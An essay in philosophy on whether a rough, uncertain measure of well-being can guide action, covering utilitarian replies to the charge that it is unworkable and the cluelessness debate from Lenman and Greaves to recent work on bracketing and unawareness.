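# Well-being as an objective: whether a rough, uncertain measure can guide action, and whether it can be maximised

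## The charge of unworkability and the usual defence

Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. People who hold a welfare-based ethics judge acts and policies mainly by their effects on well-being. The best-known view of this kind is utilitarianism, which in its standard modern form says that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total well-being, with everyone's counted equally. Jeremy Bentham published his version in 1789, and John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick reworked the doctrine over the following century. A good deal of economics and public policy still rests on utilitarian assumptions.

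The most familiar objections concern what utilitarianism would permit (a sheriff hanging an innocent man to stop a riot, say) or how much it would demand of people with money to give away. Critics who raise a more practical objection leave all that aside. They allow that well-being may be what matters, and deny that anyone can act on the fact. Mulgan (2007), in *Understanding Utilitarianism*, sets out their argument in four steps, which come to this:

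1. Utilitarianism requires us to maximise human happiness.
2. So if we do not know what would maximise it, we cannot know what utilitarianism requires.
3. We have no idea what would maximise it.
4. So we have no idea what utilitarianism requires.

To reach step 4, a critic must show that we have almost no idea what utilitarianism requires. Someone who cannot pick out the best of a hundred options may still know that ninety of them are terrible, and so know that utilitarianism requires none of those ninety. Critics can easily show that nobody knows the maximum exactly, but this implies only that nobody knows exactly what to do. The usual defence of welfare-based ethics is that rough knowledge is enough to tell many better acts from worse ones.

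### Four kinds of ignorance

Critics who assert step 3 may have any of four difficulties in mind.

An agent foresees only a few of the effects of an act, because they continue for years and depend partly on other people's decisions.

Well-being has no obvious unit, and we have no instrument for measuring amounts of pleasure or pain. Yet Sidgwick (1907) pointed out in *Methods of Ethics* that anyone who wants to maximise total happiness must assume that pleasures and pains have "determinate quantitative relations to each other".

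Gains to different people are hard to compare. A woman who could measure her own gains perfectly would still need some way to compare them with her neighbour's.

There is no time to calculate. Most choices are over before anyone could finish the sum.

Mulgan divides the problems into uncertainty about what will happen and uncertainty about how to value it. Shortage of time fits neither category, because a person in a hurry might be able to work out everything relevant if given longer. Keeping all four problems separate is useful because solving one can leave the others unsolved. Better forecasting, for example, would reduce our ignorance of effects but would not supply the missing unit, and a shortcut for saving time would not help if there were nothing to calculate.

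### What there is to measure

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* notes that utilitarians disagree about what well-being consists in. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of pain. Preference theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that several things, such as knowledge and achievement, are good for a person in their own right. They disagree about cases such as a contented man who has achieved nothing, or a woman who gets what she wanted and takes no pleasure in it, but they rarely disagree about large evils. Mulgan observes that famine is bad for people on any remotely plausible theory.

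Whatever well-being is, nobody can aim directly at the largest actual amount of it, because nobody knows the outcome beforehand. In Mulgan's example, an evil genius locks you in a room with two buttons. Button X has a 1 per cent chance of electrocuting your friend Bertold, and button Y has a 99 per cent chance. You press X, and Bertold dies. Anyone who judges acts by their actual results has to say you did wrong, but most utilitarians judge by probabilities and say you did right. They can also fault an agent who never tried to find out what the buttons do. If an instruction manual is lying unread on the desk, pressing a button at random is wrong because reading the manual first was a better option.

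The usual way to combine probabilities with values is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Mulgan calculates it first in money and then in well-being, for a person who starts with nothing. He supposes that £100 would give this person 10 points of well-being, £200 would give 15, and £1,000,000 only 25, since each extra pound does less good than the one before.

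| Option | What it offers | Expected pounds | Expected well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% chance of £100, 50% chance of £200 | 150 | 12.5 |
| B | 99% chance of nothing, 1% chance of £1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| C | 70% chance of £200, 30% chance of nothing | 140 | 10.5 |
| D | £100 for certain | 100 | 10 |

Mulgan admits that the points are artificially exact. For the choice between A and B this makes no difference. The million would have to be worth 1,250 points instead of 25, fifty times his figure, before B drew level with A. The choice between C and D is another matter. If £200 is worth 14 points and not 15, C falls to 9.8 and D wins. (Some people would take D in any case, because it is certain, and Mulgan suggests that they may want a more cautious rule than expected value.)

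A coarse measure of well-being gets large differences right but is unreliable about small ones, or leaves some aspects out. If imprecision is its only flaw, it can still identify the better of two options that are far apart. It can't reliably rank two options that are half a point apart, but choosing the worse one loses very little. This is a large part of why rough knowledge is as useful as it is. A measure that leaves something out, however, can rate two options as about equal when one is much better.

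Two coarse measures matter most in practice. A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is a year of life weighted by a health score from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (full health). A treatment that gives a patient four extra years at a score of 0.5 yields two QALYs. A WELLBY is one point on a 0 to 10 scale of life satisfaction, for one person for one year. A programme that raises ten people's life satisfaction by half a point for two years yields ten WELLBYs.

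### Doing without a unit

J. J. C. Smart argued that utilitarians can often manage without a unit of measurement. In his half of *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), he asks a benevolent person to imagine all the consequences of each of two acts and say which total situation she prefers. She only has to rank the two situations, which requires no arithmetic. He thinks almost everyone would prefer a million people who are well fed, free of pain and enjoying their work to 999,999 such people plus one with toothache.

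Smart saw that probability complicates the comparison, because agents never choose between total situations, only between acts that might each lead to many situations. His ingenious way round this was to replace probabilities with groups of people. Suppose an act gives Smith a four in five chance of the pleasure of an ice cream and a one in five chance of toothache. Smart imagines five people just like Smith, four eating ice cream and one with toothache, and compares them with the group that stands for the alternative. One can then prefer one group to the other without adding anything up.

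The device requires numerical probabilities, but Smart thought it meaningless to assign one to the outbreak of a new war. He appealed instead to everyday decisions. A man wondering whether to move his family to a tropical country considers the climate and the risks of a change of government or an epidemic, and reaches an overall judgement. If people can do this for themselves, Smart argued, it is idle to claim that they cannot do it for humanity, and where precise methods are lacking "our imprecise methods must just serve their turn".

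Smart then partly retracted this, since a man's belief that he can weigh probabilities does not prove that doing so makes sense. He conceded that utilitarianism lacks a secure theoretical basis until someone supplies an adequate theory of objective probability. He added that ordinary prudence lacks one too, as does any ethics that includes a duty to do good to others. This is a fair reply to most critics, who do think it matters whether they help or harm people, but it leaves the problem unsolved. Smart also had to assume that remote effects usually fade to nothing. If they do not, an agent may face cluelessness, having no idea whether the total effects of one act are better or worse than those of another.

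### Mill's almanack

Mill's best-known reply answers the complaint that people have no time to work out the effects of an act before doing it. In "What Utilitarianism Is", the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill (1863) compares this to saying that nobody can live by Christianity because nobody has time to read both Testaments before every act. He answers that there has been plenty of time, since people have been learning what kinds of act tend to do good and harm for the whole past of the human species. The ordinary rules of morality reflect what they learned, so a man tempted to steal does not need to start investigating whether theft makes people unhappy.

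Mill calls such rules secondary principles. He compares them to the landmarks and signposts a traveller uses even when he knows his destination. Sailors likewise depend on astronomy, but they do not work out the tables in the *Nautical Almanack* themselves; they "go to sea with it ready calculated". Mill believes that philosophers could already improve on many of the received rules, and that people still have much to learn about the effects of actions. But he thinks it is a mistake to skip the rules and test each act directly against the general happiness. He reserves that test for cases where secondary principles conflict, as when only a lie will keep information from a criminal and so save someone from great and undeserved harm.

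As an answer about time this seems to me complete enough that nobody should still be pressing the objection in its simple form.

The defence does less for the other difficulties. Astronomers could calculate the almanack because they had an exact theory and could check its predictions against the sky. The rule against theft came from long experience rather than calculation, and that experience is good evidence about common acts in familiar conditions but poor evidence about anything new. Mill also sends people back to the general happiness when rules conflict, so they need measurement in the cases where experience has helped least.

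### Sidgwick's doubts about his own dinner

Sidgwick examined more closely than Mill whether anyone can compare amounts of pleasure. He took the easiest version of the problem, one person comparing his own pleasures, and tried it on himself. While enjoying a good dinner, he asked which dish or wine pleased him more, and very often could not decide. Even with pleasures of similar kinds, he got a definite result only when the difference was great. When he compared labour with rest, or scientific discovery with helping someone, his judgement wavered and he usually could not decide with confidence.

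A person planning ahead can also go wrong because he compares imagined feelings, and what he imagines depends on the state he is in. His tastes may change before the pleasure arrives. If he relies on other people's experience, he has to assume that they feel things as he does. Sidgwick used this last point to challenge Plato's argument that the philosopher's life is pleasanter because the philosopher has tried both sensual and intellectual pleasures and prefers the intellectual. The philosopher's senses may be dull, and the sensualist may be capable of only a faint version of the philosopher's delight.

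Sidgwick reported that he still compared pleasures and pains and relied on the results in practice, though he concluded that it would be highly desirable to find another method to check and supplement them. A careful man's continued use of a method is weak evidence that it works, and Smart's worry about probabilities applies here as well. The better support for the defence is Sidgwick's finding that his comparisons failed over small differences but held up over large ones, at least between similar pleasures, which is how a coarse measure behaves.

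The obvious second method is to consult Mill's store of common experience, which Sidgwick also examined. Common opinion recommends health, wealth, friendship, family affection and fame as sources of happiness, but Sidgwick found serious conflicts and ambiguities in it even within his own time and country. Researchers have since gathered another kind of evidence by asking large numbers of people how happy they are. Mulgan reports that the correlations they find are remarkably stable from country to country, and that people who are healthier or in stable relationships tend to be happier, although philosophers may doubt that the questionnaires measure well-being.

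### What makes an act right, and how to choose one

Philosophers now turn first to a more general reply, which distinguishes two things a moral theory might provide. A criterion of rightness specifies what makes an act right. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose, such as a rule, a habit or a calculation. Bales (1971) argued in *Act-utilitarianism* that objections from practical difficulty fail because critics do not distinguish the two sharply enough. Utilitarians offer the effect on total well-being as the criterion, which does not imply that anyone should try to calculate that effect.

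Calculating may even lead to worse results by the criterion of well-being. A nurse who paused before each dose to estimate its consequences for everyone would do less good than one who followed the ward's checklist, so by that criterion the nurse should follow the checklist. R. M. Hare developed this idea into a two-level theory. In daily life people act on simple principles they have absorbed; in reflection they use utilitarian reasoning to decide which principles to absorb and what to do when those principles conflict. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, classes views like Hare's and Peter Railton's as indirect utilitarianism.

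Current defenders use the same idea to answer shocking counterexamples. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by secretly killing a sixth person for his organs. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Objections to Utilitarianism and Responses*, reply that killing innocent people is typically disastrous, and that a real surgeon would have no good reason to believe this case was an exception. An agent who knows the limits of her judgement follows the ordinary norm because doing so has higher expected value.

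Critics find this too convenient. To them, a criterion that nobody can apply directly seems useless, and a theory that never guides a choice could be attached to any way of living. Frazier (1994), in *Act Utilitarianism and Decision Procedures*, considers the complaint that utilitarian theories are worthless for deciding what to do, and the reply that one can assess them purely as accounts of what makes acts right. He finds the reply somewhat unappealing but effective.

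The reply is more appealing once one sees that a criterion can guide action indirectly, by giving people a reason to prefer one rule to another. Mulgan notes that nobody can write out the ideal moral code in full, but one may know that any code with a firm ban on torture would have better consequences than the same code without it. A utilitarian can also treat a long-standing rule as probably beneficial, because a society has survived and flourished under it, and still look for rules that no longer suit their circumstances or that serve only the powerful. Bentham made the latter complaint about the lawyers of his day.

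But telling good decision procedures from bad ones takes information. To know that the checklist does more good than the nurse's estimates, someone must have at least a rough idea of what each does for patients. If step 3 of the charge were literally true, nobody could know this, and utilitarianism could still be true but would make no difference to anybody. So the distinction between criterion and procedure is not a sufficient defence alone. It moves the need for measurement from single acts to rules and habits, where there is more time and more evidence, but the defence still depends on rough knowledge being good enough.

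### Jane in the isolation chamber

Mulgan gives a case that reduces the problem to one person's well-being. Jane has an immune deficiency and must live in an isolation chamber. You are her only link with the outside world, your decisions do not affect your own well-being, and you care only about hers.

Some decisions about Jane's well-being are easy. You should not feed her cyanide, give her electric shocks or attack her with a machete. Jane could conceivably have a metabolism so strange that cyanide would do her good, but given what you know about human beings, the chance is small enough to disregard. You can therefore choose food over cyanide without a theory of well-being or a unit to measure it in.

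Then suppose that you have a kilogram of chocolate and a kilogram of strawberries, and the robot that serves the chamber can deliver only one of them today. You learn that 60 per cent of people prefer chocolate. If you can find out nothing about Jane herself, Mulgan advises you to go with the majority. He acknowledges that this reasoning looks odd on a larger scale. If 70 per cent of people would also rather be dentists than philosophers, applying it to the whole world would mean giving everyone chocolate and sending them all to dental school. General statistics are a poor substitute for facts about the person, so you should try to learn about Jane, perhaps by studying her physiology, giving her a questionnaire, or seeing what her relatives like.

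You could instead let Jane choose. Mulgan argues that this works on any of the main theories of well-being, so you can do well by her without first settling what well-being is. For a preference theorist, giving Jane what she wants is the aim itself. For a hedonist, her choice is strong evidence of what will bring her pleasure, because she is probably a better judge of that than you are. Objective list theorists could in principle overrule her, if dentistry were a worthier achievement than the philosophy she prefers. In practice, most of their lists include pleasure and the satisfaction of preferences, and many give special weight to a person's own choice.

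Her choice is still only evidence. Sidgwick thought people continually misjudged how much pleasure things would give them, and Jane may never have tasted a strawberry. A single choice also shows which she prefers but not by how much. Gambles can show more. If Jane turns down certain strawberries for a 50 per cent chance of chocolate and otherwise nothing, chocolate is worth at least twice as much to her as strawberries. You could vary the odds until she no longer cares which option she gets, and so put her likes on a scale with a unit. The numbers will be misleading if Jane dislikes risk for its own sake, like the person who takes £100 for certain over option C. The unit also applies only to Jane. If a second patient wanted the same kilogram of chocolate, you would need an interpersonal comparison, a judgement of whose gain is larger.

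Nobody can offer a whole population a series of gambles, so for large groups Mulgan suggests using proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for well-being. If a policy raises average health, income, literacy, civil rights and political freedom, this is very good evidence that it improves well-being, even though nobody can calculate by how much. The evidence is good partly because all the proxies improve together. If a policy raised incomes but cut political freedom, its supporters and opponents would need some way to weigh one against the other.

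### Three tasks for a measure

How good a measure has to be depends on what people use it for, and it helps to separate three uses.

The least demanding use of a measure is to judge between two given options. The measure only has to rank the two correctly. The person choosing can see both options and may notice what the measure leaves out, as anyone would notice that one of the packages for Jane contained cyanide.

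Ranking a long list is harder. A hundred medical treatments make 4,950 pairs, and many will be too close for a coarse measure to order reliably. The items also differ in kind, so ranking them requires comparisons like those Sidgwick could not make between labour and rest. If a budget runs out partway down the list, small errors around that point decide which patients get treated. People can at least review the list before anyone acts on it and remove whatever looks absurd.

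The hardest task is to specify a quantity for a system to maximise over options that nobody has listed. Suppose an engineer automates Jane's chamber and sets the machine to maximise the satisfaction score that she enters each evening. Chocolate might raise the score, but so might a sedative in her breakfast or a fault in the device that records her answers. A person choosing for Jane would never include the sedative or the fault among the options, so they wouldn't need a measure that could rank them. The engineer's score has to rank them correctly, along with options nobody has thought of. If it ranks a bad option too high, a search for the highest score is likely to find that option.

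## Saving a life without knowing its distant effects

A doctor deciding whether to save a patient's life needs hardly any measure of well-being. If the patient has good years ahead of her, recovery is far better for her than death on every theory of what makes a life go well, so rough knowledge should be enough here if it ever is.

In "Consequentialism and Cluelessness" (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that most of the effects of saving a life lie in a future we cannot foresee. Even a doctor who could measure well-being perfectly would therefore have no idea whether saving a patient makes the world better. Lenman aimed his argument at consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. Utilitarianism is one version of this view.

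### Richard, Angie and Hitler

Lenman sets his story in what is now southern Germany, a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. A bandit called Richard has raided a village and killed everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie. He finds her hiding in a house that is about to burn, and on a whim he lets her live. Angie is an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Hitler's millions of victims are also victims of Richard's decision to spare her. In a later version, a doctor saves the woman's life, which removes the distraction of Richard's other crimes.

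Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, points out that Angie is not unusual in having Hitler as a descendant. Everyone has two parents, four grandparents and so on, so Hitler has about 2 to the power of 100 lines of descent from Angie's generation. That is far more than the number of people alive then, so he must descend from many of them several times over. Most people of that era who have any descendants in the twentieth century have Hitler among them. By the same reasoning, Angie was probably also an ancestor of many of the people who defeated him.

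Saving a pregnant woman affects who is born later, but so do trivial acts. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, imagines pausing on the way home to help an old lady across the road. Both people then reach every later point on their journeys at a slightly different time. They briefly hold up other pedestrians, who hold up others. Some of the people affected were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds almost certainly means that a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. Everything this child does that the other child would not have done is a consequence of helping the old lady, including the effects on later conceptions. The number of people who owe their existence to the act therefore grows from one generation to the next.

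The difference in value between two children's lives is usually greater than the value of one safe road crossing. Saving a life is a much larger benefit, but it is the benefit of one life, and the act eventually changes who exists in whole populations.

### Do the effects fade, or cancel out?

Smart compared remote effects to ripples on a pond, which soon die away. G. E. Moore had more hesitantly suggested something similar in 1903. But if saving a life changes who is born, its effects grow over time. Moore wrote before anyone knew much about genetics, and Shiller thinks he may not have grasped how far the effects of such a change can spread.

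Greaves uses the mathematics of random walks to argue that good and bad surprises don't fully cancel out, and that what remains grows as they accumulate. Suppose someone moves a counter one step to the right each time a coin lands heads and one step to the left each time it lands tails. The counter's average final position is its starting point, but its average distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of tosses. The distance is about 8 steps after 100 tosses, 80 after 10,000 and 800 after a million. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that one act has better actual consequences than another.

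Shiller disputes this for a world in which many events are matters of genuine chance. Richard's mercy raised the probability of Hitler's birth, since Angie was Hitler's ancestor, but it may have made no difference to the probability that somebody much like him would be born. Placing the three of diamonds on top of a pack has no effect on which card comes up after a fair shuffle, and Shiller thinks the intervening centuries shuffle history in the same way. In another of his examples, one coin lands heads 98 per cent of the time and a second lands tails 98 per cent of the time. Whenever a coin lands against its bias, the other coin is used for the next toss. If the heads-biased coin is tossed first, the chance that the hundredth toss lands heads is a little under 51 per cent.

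His argument depends on a question in physics that nobody has settled. It also requires the leftover effect on probabilities to be extremely small. If an act raised the chance of a catastrophe that kills ten billion people by only one in a billion, it would still cause ten deaths in expectation. (Shiller expects far smaller shifts, because chance events leave a staggering number of futures open after any act.)

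If there is genuine chance in the world, there may also be no fact about which future Richard would have produced by killing Angie, which would make it unclear what "the actual consequences" of the act he didn't choose are. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that consequentialists who judge acts by actual results have a far worse problem than cluelessness, because the foundations of their view are dubious.

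### Lenman's argument, premise by premise

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"*, a handout for an ethics course, divides the argument into nine steps. Shortened, they run:

1. Acts that affect who is born normally have massive consequences that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the most important acts affect who is born, and so, indirectly, do very many trivial ones.
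3. So the foreseeable consequences of these acts are a drop in the ocean.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly.
6. Hitler's starting the Holocaust affected who was born.
7. So if consequentialism is true, we can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly.
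8. But we can tell.
9. So consequentialism is false.

The first five steps of Lenman's argument show only that consequentialism leaves us ignorant of which acts are right, which a consequentialist might accept with regret. He needs the example of the Holocaust to argue that consequentialism is false, since nobody will accept that Hitler's guilt is an open question.

One response is to narrow what counts as a consequence. In ordinary speech, we often treat someone else's free choice as breaking a chain of causes, and in that sense Hitler's crimes are not consequences of Richard's mercy. The doubt raised in the handout about this response seems right. A person's reasons to give to famine relief do not depend on whether drought or a corrupt government caused the famine, so a consequentialist has little reason to ignore harm just because another person's choice came in between.

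Most consequentialists reject step 4 instead. They judge acts by expected value, as they do in Mulgan's case of the two buttons.

### An expected gain of one life

Suppose that saving the patient has a foreseen gain of 1, measured in lives saved. Suppose also that the unforeseen effects of saving her, compared with letting her die, follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000. The unforeseen effects are then typically hundreds of times larger than the foreseen gain, and as likely to be good as bad. The expected gain is still 1, because the unforeseen effects average 0. Saving her turns out better overall whenever the unforeseen effects are above −1, which has a chance of about 50.04 per cent.

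So a doctor who judges by expected well-being can know that she should save the patient, even though she can't know that history will go better as a result. The chance that it will is barely above 50%.

Lenman asked why anyone should follow expected value if it is so loosely connected with what actually happens. Richard Chappell replies that people never had good reason to think following it makes the best outcome more likely. Most of us would prefer a 10 per cent chance of saving a million people to the certainty of saving one, though the gamble will probably turn out worse. We take the gamble because it would save so many more people if it succeeded.

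Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) argues on statistical grounds that the objection is too pessimistic about actual results, because we have good reason to think certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. The invented figures above can illustrate why repetition helps. If a health service saves many patients, the hidden effects might add up like separate bets. Alternatively, saving one patient may already make the future so random that saving more cannot make it any more random.

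| Lives saved | Chance that the total is better, if hidden effects add up like separate bets | Chance that the total is better, if one act already reshuffles the future |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.04% | 50.04% |
| 1,000 | 51.3% | 84.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 84.1% | almost 100% |

The foreseen gains accumulate faster than the random ones on both assumptions. But repetition does not protect against a hidden effect that tends in one direction. If each life saved had unforeseen costs that averaged 2, every rescue would have an expected loss of 1, and saving more people would make an overall loss more likely. The reply therefore depends on the assumption that the unforeseen effects average 0.

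### The principle of indifference

Lenman objected to this assumption. To get a mean of 0, the doctor must treat each distant disaster as equally likely whether or not she saves the patient. Her only reason for doing so is that she has no evidence either way. She is relying on the principle of indifference, which requires equal confidence in possibilities when the evidence favours none of them.

The general form of the principle leads to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and you know nothing about the covers. The book is either red or not red, so the probability of red is a half. But it is also red, green, blue, yellow or some other colour, so the probability of red is a fifth. Many philosophers have concluded that the principle is false.

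Greaves thinks they have rejected too much. The book example shows that an unrestricted principle is false, but some restricted version may still be true. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to an extra murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an equally plausible story in which failing to help her does. Someone with no reason to prefer the first story would be wrong to be 90 per cent confident in it. Greaves adds that researchers who draw conclusions from medical trials usually start from a similar even-handed assumption. She admits that nobody yet knows how to state the right restrictions.

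Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, is less optimistic about the principle but defends its use. She argues that we have no independent defence of it, but need it for practical reasoning of any kind. For example, a purely selfish man deciding which train to catch has no idea what chance meetings or accidents either journey will bring, so he treats these as balancing out. Mason's argument shows that Lenman's objection would undermine far more than consequentialism, but it doesn't show that the principle is true. Together with Greaves's example, though, it is enough to justify using the principle in the case of the old lady and the road.

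Lenman made three further objections, all less serious. The first was that the reason we can see for saving a life must be extremely weak compared with the enormous stakes we can't see. But a life is worth just as much when other lives are also at stake. In the calculation above, the expected gain is 1 whether the standard deviation is 1,000 or a billion.

He also called it sophistry to equate an expected value of zero that comes from total ignorance with one that comes from knowing that nothing important will happen. The two states are very different. If the gods gave you a box and told you only that opening it would either cause or prevent a future holocaust, you would be right to feel dread and to give a great deal to learn more. Neither would be true of a box you knew was empty. But if you can't learn more, the dread gives you no reason to open the box or to leave it shut.

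Finally, Lenman suggested that some trivial acts might have no massive hidden effects. If hidden stakes weaken our reasons, we could have stronger reasons to do those trivial things than to save lives, which is absurd. Like the first objection, this one fails because hidden stakes do not weaken our reasons.

### Bed nets and the size of the population

The indifference argument works when each speculation about one act has an exact counterpart for the other. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. In complex cluelessness, there are some reasons to think that one act's unforeseen effects would tend to be substantially better and other reasons to think that the alternative's would, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

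Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bed nets. The charity's evaluators count the young children the nets save from dying of malaria. Each child who lives also adds one person to the population for perhaps 60 years, and may go on to have children. But parents may have fewer children when fewer die. If the population ends up larger, that might speed up economic and technological progress, or it might exhaust resources and damage the environment. The donation could also do political harm, because when outsiders pay for clinics, governments may do less for health and citizens may stop demanding more.

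In slides on the same subject, Greaves compares the child's gain with the knock-on effects. If saving a life costs $3,000, or about $50 per QALY, the child gains about 60 QALYs. The knock-on effects almost certainly amount to more than that, and nobody knows whether they are good or bad.

The principle of indifference does not help here, because the arguments that the world has too many people and the arguments that it has too few are not symmetrical. They concern different facts, and inconclusive arguments for and against a claim do not by themselves make it exactly 50 per cent likely.

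Lenman's own case is of this kind. A doctor who saves a pregnant woman adds at least two people to the population, and then their descendants. The doctor has the donor's problem on a smaller scale, and helping the old lady across the road is a much clearer example of simple cluelessness. Yim (2019), in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails altogether, so that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. Even if the distinction holds, Greaves's reply to Lenman covers fewer rescues than it first appears to.

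### When a single probability seems arbitrary

One response to complex cluelessness is to make a best guess. The donor settles on a probability that a larger population would be harmful, works out the expected value and acts on it. Greaves allows that this may be correct in the end. But another reasonable donor with the same evidence could pick a different probability and reach the opposite conclusion.

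Many philosophers therefore represent such a donor's beliefs with a range of probabilities. On the usual rule, one act is better than another only if its expected value is higher on every probability in the range. Andreas Mogensen argued in "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021) that, under this rule, a donor cannot say whether giving to the Against Malaria Foundation is better than giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children.

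*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) assigns numbers to the case. Saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. The effect on future generations is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 otherwise. If the donor chooses Make-A-Wish, the probability that resources run out is 30 per cent, so the expected value is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If she chooses bed nets, the probability could be anything from 30 to 80 per cent, so the expected value could be anything from 15 down to −60. The nets have a lower expected value than Make-A-Wish once the probability exceeds 36 per cent, so a rise of six percentage points cancels the tenfold difference in foreseen benefits.

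(On these figures the nets can harm future generations but never help them. A range of 20 to 80 per cent would represent doubt in both directions, and the nets would then come to anything from −60 to 30.)

Greaves compares three rules for what the donor may do. A liberal rule permits any act unless some alternative is better across the whole range, so both donations are permissible. A restrictive rule permits an act only if it is best across the whole range, so neither donation is permissible. The third rule makes it indeterminate which donation is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising explanation of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. The liberal rule makes the donor's position too much like that of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equally good piles of hay when it could have eaten either. But she also observes that people choose careers and decide whether to give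 up caffeine with similarly complex reasons on both sides, and most of them still manage to decide.

The liberal rule awkwardly implies that a donor might have no more reason to support the Against Malaria Foundation than an imaginary For Malaria Foundation that spreads the disease. In a 2020 paper on heuristics for clueless agents, David Thorstad and Mogensen criticise rules based on ranges of probability for permitting too much. They defend heuristics, simple rules of thumb that leave out the distant future, as a rational way to make ordinary decisions. Lenman had anticipated part of this, arguing that consequentialists are as clueless about the results of following a decision procedure as they are about the results of a single act. Thorstad and Mogensen's defence is stronger because it concerns whether the agent is deliberating sensibly, which she can judge without knowing how the next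 thousand years will go.

Rejecting ranges would not remove the problem in any case. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, sketches a model of cluelessness that does without them.

Chappell thinks that we should value saving a child's life at the one life we can see it saves, and that the burden is on the sceptic to produce a better estimate. This is a convincing reply to the worry that the child might grow up to be another Hitler. It is less convincing against the arguments about population, which give specific reasons to revise the estimate, though some imply a higher value and others a lower one. Someone who gives a few hundred dollars may still reasonably ignore these arguments, since she has little hope of settling the matter, but a foundation that gives away billions can pay for research.

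Kollin and colleagues turn the common-sense response into a formal theory, which they call bracketing. In the simpler version, the donor sets aside everyone for whom she is clueless about which option is best. With the wider range, she sets aside future generations, compares 10 for the child with malaria with 1 for the child with a wish, and donates to provide bed nets.

This version has a serious flaw. Suppose option A is worse than option B by 1 for Ann, whatever happens. If it rains, A is better by 10 for Bill and worse by 5 for Carol; if it stays dry, the figures for Bill and Carol swap. Someone with a wide enough range of probabilities for rain is clueless about both Bill and Carol, so she sets them aside and picks B for Ann's sake. Yet A is better by 4 in total whether or not it rains. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version based on the largest groups of people about whom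 the agent is not clueless. Ann, Bill and Carol together form such a group, and A is the right choice for that group. Both versions can still rank options in a circle, which could lead someone to make a series of trades that leaves her worse off with nothing gained. Kollin and colleagues address this with a rule for sequences of choices.

### Effects that nobody has thought of

A range of probabilities still requires a list of possibilities to attach them to. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that nobody has such a list. A doctor in 1800 could not have assigned a probability to nuclear war, because she had no concept of it, and we are presumably in the same position about much of what will matter. DiGiovanni holds that our intuitive judgements cannot allow for such factors precisely enough, and that including them makes an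 act's expected value too imprecise to compare with that of any alternative. People who care impartially about all consequences would then have no justification, on those grounds, for preferring any act to any other.

One of the many replies to the argument comes from a reader commenting on DiGiovanni's summary, *Cluelessness*, who insists that probabilities should be sharp, meaning single numbers rather than ranges. This would defeat the argument at its first step. The answer is that we cannot treat the unknown good and bad effects as exactly balanced merely because we do not know which are larger. Discovering one new possible consequence should change our view of those still undiscovered, and this upsets the balance. The reader makes the good point that if discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we can correct the estimates, and so we are not clueless.

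But an estimate isn't balanced just because we know of no bias in it. Several large considerations we have discovered, such as population growth, point in different directions for different reasons, and the undiscovered ones may well be similar. DiGiovanni's argument is best understood as describing a form of complex cluelessness in which we haven't discovered most of the relevant arguments.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* defends the natural reaction on pragmatic grounds, arguing that a person can have consequentialist reasons to prefer one act even when probabilities are imprecise and neither act has a higher expected value across the whole range. DiGiovanni accepts that in everyday matters our picture of the options can be detailed enough to justify a best guess. He therefore needs to explain why it is always too coarse when the aim is to benefit everyone impartially, and critics have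 described artificial cases in which it seems detailed enough even for that aim.

In a discussion of *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, a commenter raised a similar doubt, objecting that the reasoning would apply equally to self-interest, and added, "I will not be wandering blindly into the road outside my hotel room". The objection is weaker than it looks, because effects on one's own life end with that life and people have a great deal of evidence about the dangers of walking into traffic. The impartial altruist has to add up effects over centuries without such evidence.

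### Whose problem it is

Cluelessness is a problem for every plausible moral theory, not only those based on well-being, because, as Greaves notes, they all give some weight to consequences, including unforeseeable ones. According to the paralysis argument, a theory that treats causing harm as worse than failing to prevent it may face a worse problem. When you drive to the shops, you change the timing of other people's journeys, and so cause some deaths and prevent others. A utilitarian can treat these as balancing in expectation. If causing a death counts for more than preventing one, they do not balance, and the safest course might be to stay at home and keep still.

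Lenman answered that people should ordinarily not treat the invisible consequences of their acts as a moral concern. The box from the gods makes that hard to accept, because someone who did not care whether opening it would cause a holocaust would lack something as a moral agent.

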